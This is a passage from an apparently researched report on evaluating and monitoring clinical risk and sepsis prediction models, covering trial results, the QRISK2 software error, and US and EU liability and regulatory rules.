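The best result so far comes from a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that learns from what nurses record. Worried nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes, and the software treats this pattern as a warning. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death prevented for every 250 admissions. Stays were also shorter in units with the system.

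CONCERN depends on nurses continuing to watch their patients closely. If they waited for the warning instead, they would record less, and the software would have less to detect. A hospital using such a system should monitor how often nurses check patients as well as how well the score predicts.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of software that read hospital patients' electrocardiograms and warned physicians which patients were at high risk of dying. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and fewer patients died when their physicians received the warnings.

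Trials of sepsis alerts have mostly measured how quickly treatment began. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 septic patients in one emergency department. A flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* seems to describe the same trial and identifies the flag as Epic's. So a model that did badly in other hospitals' accuracy tests may still have helped when a pharmacist acted on it, though the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the pharmacist.

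In a Thai hospital, a randomised trial of a different alert raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Both sets of results cover only patients who had sepsis. They leave out everyone who received antibiotics because of a false alert, so they cannot show the net effect on all the patients the software scored.

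An accurate score can also make no difference to how many patients die. ReachMD reports a randomised trial of RISKINDEX, which uses routine blood tests, age and sex to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for physicians' own judgements. Among 1,303 emergency patients, 45 died in the group whose physicians saw the score and 45 in the other group. The physicians saw it only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. That order protects their independent judgement, but it may also make the score unlikely to change their decisions.

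The trial was too small to settle the question, since its results are compatible with anything from about 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths to about 2.9 points more. It would almost certainly have missed a benefit the size of CONCERN's, which was 0.4 points, or a harm of the same size.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial in several hospitals, in which every group eventually gets the system, in random order. Researchers can then compare groups that have it with groups still waiting in the same month. The design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce a model everywhere. The research team includes staff of VUNO, a Korean medical software company, so an independent analysis would be valuable.

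### Which patients stand to gain

Even a model that beats an older score may add little for most patients. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint on 15 Danish hospitals, compared four ways of predicting death within 24 hours. They ranged from a version of the National Early Warning Score without blood pressure and temperature to a machine-learning model that used vital signs, laboratory results and medical history.

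Because treatment can hide risk, the researchers used a weighting method that makes treated and untreated patients more comparable. The method can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

The machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for the standard score. Its net benefit, which weighs patients found against false alerts, was higher by at most 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

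The published version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, and *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results by risk group. The model's advantage was 0.9 per 10,000 among low-risk patients, who had a standard score of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 among high-risk patients, who had a score of 7 or more. Dropping blood pressure and temperature led to a loss of 0.1 per 10,000 in the low-risk group and 60.2 per 10,000 in the high-risk group.

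Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for unstable patients. The rates alone do not justify this, because low-risk patients are far more numerous. With the complex model, a hospital with 20,000 low-risk and 300 high-risk admissions would correctly identify about two more patients in each group. Patients with a standard score of 7 or more already get urgent attention in most hospitals that use the score, so an extra warning may change little. The few low-risk patients identified only by the complex model may benefit more, since no one is already worried about them. The study used old records, so it cannot show whether using the complex model would help either group live longer.

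### Seven years of wrong scores

All these studies assume that the software calculates the score correctly, but a mistake can last for years. English GPs use QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. In April 2016 TPP, which supplies the record system SystmOne, found that the version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne had been giving wrong scores, possibly since 2009.

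The QRISK2 formula was sound, but QRISK2 and SystmOne used different diagnosis codes. The software that translated one set into the other contained errors, and some codes were missing. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the fault affected about 100 patients in each of some 2,600 practices.

Most scores were only slightly wrong, but a slight error matters near a treatment threshold. Until 2014, when the threshold was lowered to 10%, English guidance recommended statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for patients with a ten-year risk above 20%. Under the old threshold, a patient whose true risk was 21% might have scored 18% because a code for an illness that raises the risk was missing, and so might never have heard about statins.

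Doctors had little chance of noticing the error from a single case, because a heart attack may come years after the calculation and a patient with an 18% risk may have one anyway. The overall pattern also looked normal, since scores were too high for some patients and too low for others. According to the NHS England letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did users of the online version. Comparing the original scores with re-entered ones for a few dozen patients with varied illnesses would probably have revealed the fault.

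The response to the errors was better than their detection. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, the UK's medicines and devices regulator had the tool disabled, and GPs who tried to open it were directed to the online version. TPP corrected the codes and validated the calculator before switching it back on. NHS England asked GPs to start with the missed patients, those who were not taking statins and whose recalculated risk was 20% or more. It also arranged to trace people who had moved to other practices.

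Nobody could work out the correct score for patients who had started statins because of an inflated one. Statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so a new score below 10% might mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that the drug was working. NHS England advised GPs to explain this and let patients choose between continuing the statin and trying a period without it.

The regulator's statement (MHRA, 2016) described the overall risk to patients as low. Even if the risk to each patient is low, there could still be a number of avoidable heart attacks and strokes among more than 260,000 people, and NHS England's letter does not estimate how many.

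### A monitoring routine

A hospital can detect some problems within days and others only after months, so it needs several kinds of check.

| Check | How often | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each input that is blank, out of date or outside its usual range | Daily | A sudden change, such as blood counts missing from one ward |
| Hand-entered scores against automatic ones for a set of test patients | After every software or coding change, and at fixed intervals | Any difference |
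| Number of patients flagged, by ward | Weekly | A jump or drop with no obvious cause |
| Septic patients found, missed, and flagged only after clinicians had acted | Monthly, totalled over six months | More missed patients, or more late flags |
| Time to antibiotics for septic patients without an alert | Every six months | Slower treatment than before launch |
| Charts of low-scored patients who died or went to intensive care | Monthly | Staff cite the score as a reason not to worry |
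| Outcomes against a comparison group | At dates fixed in advance | No benefit, or harm |

The first three checks mainly look for **drift**, a change over time in the patients, the data or the care that makes a model less accurate. A laboratory may adopt a new test that gives higher readings, a hospital may open a cancer unit, or a new treatment may change which patients recover. Checks on inputs quickly find a change like the new test, but the effect of a new treatment shows up only in patients' outcomes, which take time to appear.

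At the invented hospital, with 40 septic patients a month and a sensitivity of 60%, the measured sensitivity could fall between about 45% and 75% in any month by chance alone. Over six months, the range narrows to 54% to 66%. A committee that acts on one bad month will often be reacting to chance variation, but reviewing the figures only once a year may leave a real fault uncorrected.

The hospital should count the patients the model missed in the same report as its alerts, and check how quickly those patients receive antibiotics. If they wait longer than similar patients did during the silent run, the most likely reasons are that staff now wait for the alert or that responding to alerts takes up their time.

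The chart reviews that began in the silent run should continue, because these counts leave out patients with undiagnosed sepsis. For each low-scored patient who died, two clinicians who have not seen the score should judge whether there were signs of deterioration, since knowing the score may bias their judgment. Then they can check whether an input was missing, whether a nurse raised a concern, and whether anyone mentioned the lack of an alert. They should also review some charts from before the launch this way, because delays happened then too and the model may not be the cause of every later one.

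The comparison group is the hardest part to arrange. A hospital can introduce the model ward by ward in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial, or compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. With an ethics committee's approval, it can also withhold a small random share of alerts, as long as it is uncertain whether the alerts help. This would also provide records unaffected by alerts for retraining the model.

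To have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths as large as CONCERN's, a hospital would need about 7,300 patients in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients. A hospital with 1,000 inpatients a month would need at least 15 months to reach that number. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their results.

van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European regulators on monitoring focused mostly on predictive performance. A hospital that follows it alone could satisfy its regulator and still miss the harm in the cancer example.

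### Switching the model off

Before anything goes wrong, the hospital should decide who can stop the model. If there is a fault in the data, a named person on call, day or night, should be able to suspend the alerts within the hour without waiting for a committee. Withdrawing the model for good requires more evidence, and a senior clinician who did not choose or promote it should make that decision. The hospital should write down in advance which findings lead to which response.

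| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An input is missing or has changed its meaning | Suspend the model for the affected patients, find those who had wrong scores, and retest before restarting |
| Accuracy has fallen, but patients do better than the comparison group | Keep the model, and do not retrain it on records that its own alerts have changed |
| Accuracy is steady or rising, but patients do worse than the comparison group | Switch it off |
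| Outcomes are the same after the planned number of patients | Switch it off, unless responding to alerts takes almost no staff time |
| Flagged patients do better, but unflagged ones get treatment later | Compare the gain with the loss, and restore routine checks that do not depend on the score |

The fourth response will be unpopular with people who have spent years on a model, and a small trial can miss a modest benefit. But alerts take up nurses' time every day, which leaves less time for patients without alerts. The hospital could extend the trial if the results are close, as long as it sets a new end date.

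Switching off a model carries its own risk, because staff who have worked with its alerts for two years may assume that no alert means the patient is well. The QRISK2 calculator displayed a message that it was out of use and sent doctors to a working alternative. A ward similarly needs a notice where the score used to appear, a reminder at each handover, and a return to a simple early warning score that nurses can add up themselves.

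## Legal responsibility when a prediction contributes to harm

Even a model that a hospital monitors well will miss some patients, and some of them will die. Suppose a 58-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery in the invented hospital. At 22:00 his nurse tells the physician on call that he has become confused. The physician sees no sepsis alert on her screen and does not examine him. By 05:00 he is in septic shock, and he dies two days later. In the United States, his family could sue the physician, the hospital and the model's vendor. State law governs most of these claims, so the details vary by state.

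### The claim against the physician

The family would have to prove that the physician owed the man a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his death. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Juries usually learn the standard from expert witnesses.

The missing alert is a weak defence for the physician. Drabiak notes that state laws determine who may diagnose and treat patients, and that physicians, unlike machines, owe their patients reasonable care. An expert could testify that new confusion after surgery calls for an examination whatever the software shows. In the invented hospital, confusion raised an unflagged patient's risk of sepsis from 1.8% to about 15%. The lack of an alert would help the physician more if the man had looked well, because a careful doctor might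 not have suspected sepsis either.

Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a patient who needed antibiotics at 22:00 gets them at 05:00 and dies. Suppose also that, of 100 patients in his condition at 22:00, 40 would survive with immediate treatment and 25 with the delay. He would probably have died even with immediate treatment, so his family would lose in a state that requires proof that proper care would more likely than not have saved him. Other states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival. Massachusetts, whose highest court accepted such claims in 2008, multiplies the full damages by the chance lost, here 15 percentage points, so damages of $2 million would become $300,000. If 80 of the 100 would have survived with immediate treatment and 30 with the delay, the family could claim the full amount under the more-likely-than-not rule.

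### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American physicians are independent contractors, but courts often hold the hospital responsible if the patient reasonably believed that the physician was its employee. Cohen and colleagues raised vicarious liability as an open question for predictive models, and asked who is liable for "off label" use, such as running a model on patients it was not built for.

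The family can also sue the hospital for its own negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals must keep safe and adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give and enforce adequate policies. Not every state goes that far. In a case involving a risk model, a lawyer relying on these duties would ask whether the hospital tested the model locally, who chose the threshold, and what managers did when reports showed missed patients.

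A hospital that kept using a model after its own tests showed that it missed most septic patients would have a weak legal defence. Its defence would be much stronger if it had chosen the middle threshold after weighing the detection of ten more septic patients against 140 more false alerts, because reasonable hospitals could disagree about that choice.

The family would still have to show that a better choice of threshold would have saved him. The low threshold would have flagged 10 of the 16 septic patients whom the middle one missed (about 63%). If staff respond in time to three-quarters of alerts, the chance that he would have had early treatment is only 47%, and the treatment might not have worked. The software's logs could strengthen the case if they show that his score at 22:00 lay between the two thresholds, because the low one would then certainly have flagged him. But the family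 can ask for the logs only if they learn that a model was scoring him.

### The claim against the vendor

In a product liability claim, the family would argue that the model's design was defective, that the software malfunctioned, or that the vendor gave inadequate warnings. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. If the court decides it does not, the family would have to prove that the vendor was negligent, and Drabiak points out that several developers may have built different components in different places.

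One missed patient does not prove that a model is defective, because every useful threshold misses someone. Many states also expect the patient's family to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The family would have a much stronger case with a coding fault like the one in SystmOne's version of QRISK2, or with evidence that the vendor had advertised accuracy it knew hospitals were not getting. Vendors can reply that they only have to warn the professionals who use the model, and that those professionals are then responsible for the patient.

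The family never signed the contract between the vendor and the hospital, so its liability limits do not bind them, but those limits may determine how the vendor and hospital split the damages. If a jury awards $2 million against both and the contract caps the vendor's share at a $100,000 licence fee, the hospital may have to pay the other $1.9 million. Some contracts also make the hospital reimburse the vendor for patients' claims.

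### The same patient with an alert

Now suppose the model flagged the man at 21:45 and the physician dismissed the alert without seeing him. The claim against her is stronger, because she had a specific warning and the log shows when she dismissed it. The vendor has little liability, since its model worked.

Overriding an alert is not negligent in itself, since most alerts are false. A physician who examined the man, found another likely cause for his readings and recorded her reasoning would have a good defence even if she turned out to be wrong. Dismissing the alert without examining him is harder to justify, because a flagged patient has a 24% risk of sepsis and this patient was also confused.

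The hospital's own documents would also matter more. If its policy requires staff to reassess every flagged patient within an hour, the family can use a breach as evidence of negligence, though it usually isn't conclusive. The hospital may share the blame if it sent more alerts than staff could answer, or if, like the Singapore surgical clinic, it never made clear who should act on a score.

### Does the law reward ordinary care?

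Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the law protected physicians who gave standard care, whatever the software recommended. A physician who rejected correct advice to depart from standard care would not be liable for the resulting harm, but one who followed such advice could be liable if it proved wrong. MedTech Dive reports their concern that doctors would therefore use AI only to confirm decisions they had already made, and that patients would lose the benefit wherever the software was better.

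According to HealthExec, they also expected reliance on AI to become a defence for departing from standard care well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

Their analysis was about legal doctrine, but juries decide many of these cases. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how jurors might react. A representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended a standard or nonstandard drug dose and the physician accepted or rejected it (Medical Xpress, 2021). The patient was harmed in all four. The table compares the results, which Healthcare IT News summarises, with the 2019 analysis.

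| AI recommends | Physician | Liable under the 2019 analysis? | Mock jurors' view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | No | More favourable than for rejecting it |
| Standard care | Rejects | Yes | Less favourable than for accepting it |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | Yes | No worse than for rejecting it |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects | No | No better than for accepting it |

Stremitzer said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that lawyers had assumed a physician's safest course was to reject nonstandard advice from AI, but jurors seemed to trust AI more than lawyers expected. The result shows only that rejecting such advice gave no extra protection, not that accepting it is safe.

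A sepsis alert usually prompts a check that standard care would call for anyway if the patient has signs of infection; it does not recommend a dose. A physician who ignores the alert is therefore in the second row of the table, the worst position for her on both accounts. A physician who gives antibiotics to a well-looking patient because of the score alone is closer to the third row.

### When the software was right and the doctor was wrong

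A later experiment more closely resembles the two versions of the sepsis case. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

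| The AI's role | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were clearly more hostile to a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it gave the radiologist little protection, because the differences from the group without AI were small and could be due to chance. If jurors treat a sepsis model the same way, a physician who dismissed its alert would be worse off than one whose hospital has no model, and a physician who got no alert would be hardly better off.

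Jurors were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. A defence lawyer in the sepsis case would therefore want to tell the jury that three of every four alerts were false, but the hospital can supply that figure only if it has measured it.

In March 2026 Bernstein and colleagues published a second study, in *Nature Health*, on whether the order of a radiologist's work affects how mock jurors assign liability. According to Penn State, where one of the researchers works, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who read it only once, with the result in view. This gives doctors a legal reason, besides the clinical one, to make their own assessment before looking at a score. AJMC (2026) notes that the study does not show whether reading twice also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality,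 which was the physician's situation in the first version of the sepsis case.

All three experiments used short written cases, none of which involved a risk score. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and opposing lawyers, then deliberate together. The experiments are better evidence of which facts jurors will notice than of how often physicians would lose at trial.

### What courts have decided

No American court appears to have published a decision on whether a doctor was negligent for following or overriding a risk model's score. Most malpractice claims end in settlement or dismissal, so a few such disputes may have ended without setting a precedent.

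The closest rulings involve other kinds of software and defendants other than physicians. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim against a record-system company over an ordering screen that allegedly led to the wrong schedule for monitoring a patient's oxygen. In 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let families pursue contract claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer relied on the model's predictions when its policies promised that doctors would make the decisions. That lawsuit may show how courts handle evidence about a predictive model, but it won't settle what a treating physician owes a patient.

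### Which models the FDA regulates

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices, or patterns in such signals.
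2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The 2022 version stated that software giving a risk score for a specific disease did not meet the third condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the agency deleted this statement. The agency listed some risk scores over which it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning that it could regulate them but does not intend to, but it did not say that risk scores now qualify. One of the listed examples predicts future cardiovascular events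 from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

That leniency does not extend to urgent predictions. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA will still oversee software that predicts, for instance, a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, and DocNotes (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that software that detects sepsis from real-time data also remains regulated. In practice, though, hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation, and the agency authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, only in April 2024.

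When a model counts as a device, its maker must meet the FDA's safety and quality requirements and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Hospitals must also report such deaths to both the FDA and the maker. Harm to a patient the model failed to flag can easily go unreported, because staff must first suspect that the software contributed.

The 2022 guidance also discussed automation bias, and Arnold & Porter observe that the new version dropped the passage. The new version still partly addresses the concern, because time pressure and the level of automation now count under the fourth condition, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). For example, a nurse who has two minutes to answer an alert cannot review the basis of a model with hundreds of inputs.

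### What vendors must disclose

Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required vendors of certified record systems to describe the predictive tools they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 facts that users must be able to see, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the vendor will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the list also includes uses for which the tool is unsuitable. The rule also required vendors to manage the tools' risks.

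The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record systems, proposed abolishing these "model cards" along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, kept more of the criteria but still dropped the model cards. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it also removed vendors' duties to manage risks and keep the information up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements have about three weeks left.

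ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that complying was expensive, and that the FDA and the non-discrimination rule already deal with unsafe algorithms. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few doctors read the cards at the bedside but replies, as some public comments did, that the real readers are the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This reply is stronger than ONC's argument because a committee that wants to know which definition of sepsis a model uses needs the answer once, before the purchase, and FDA review can't provide it if the tool is exempt.

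Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large health system can insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital. The change may also affect lawsuits, because a model card records what a vendor told its customers about a tool's limits. Without one, the family has less evidence for a claim about inadequate warnings, and the hospital has less evidence that it chose the tool carefully.

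### The non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including those at almost every American hospital. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes points scores on paper. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

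This duty is based on a model's inputs, which are a poor guide to whether it causes harm. The cost model that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so a hospital that only searched its tools for a race field would not find the problem. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. Age is an input to most sepsis models, so a hospital with the Tufts results would have reason to examine why its threshold missed two-thirds of septic patients under 34.

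The regulation requires reasonable efforts but not equal results. One factor the government considers in judging those efforts is whether the vendor gave the hospital information about possible discrimination. Once the model cards are no longer available, hospitals will have to request that information themselves.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover most sepsis models sold in Europe. They require makers to manage risks throughout the model's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, build in automatic logging, tell hospitals how accurate the model is and monitor it after sale. These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices, and until then makers must still meet the EU's existing device rules.

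Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the maker about serious incidents.

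Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias more directly than any of the American rules, but the trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. A hospital could train its staff, document the training and comply with the Act while its nurses still felt reassured when no alert appeared.

The Act does not itself provide compensation for a patient's family. A separate directive on defective products will make claims against vendors easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts must presume it was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers makers and sellers, so a claim against the hospital or physician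 still depends on national law.

### Over-reliance or neglect?

American malpractice law encourages clinicians to respond to alerts. Dismissing a correct alert leaves a record that jurors hold against the clinician, while a patient who gets a few unneeded doses of antibiotics rarely has an injury worth suing over. This pressure is mostly useful if the clinician responds by examining the patient. If a physician orders antibiotics to protect herself, the law is encouraging over-reliance, and patients with false alerts get drugs they don't need. A hospital policy that requires an assessment rather than treatment reduces this risk.

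The law protects patients without an alert better in principle than in practice. It does not excuse a physician who skips an examination because the software gave no alert, and mock jurors do not seem inclined to either. But a family that has never heard of the model, and may be unable to prove that earlier treatment would have worked, is unlikely to sue. A no-fault scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates patients for treatment injuries without proof of negligence, would remove some of these obstacles, though the family would still have to link a patient's death to the missed care.

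The law also gives clinicians some reason to avoid risk scores. A physician who never opens an optional calculator leaves no record of disagreeing with it, and so far no court appears to have held a doctor negligent for failing to consult one. That could change if professional guidelines recommend a particular model, because expert witnesses would then cite it as part of standard care.
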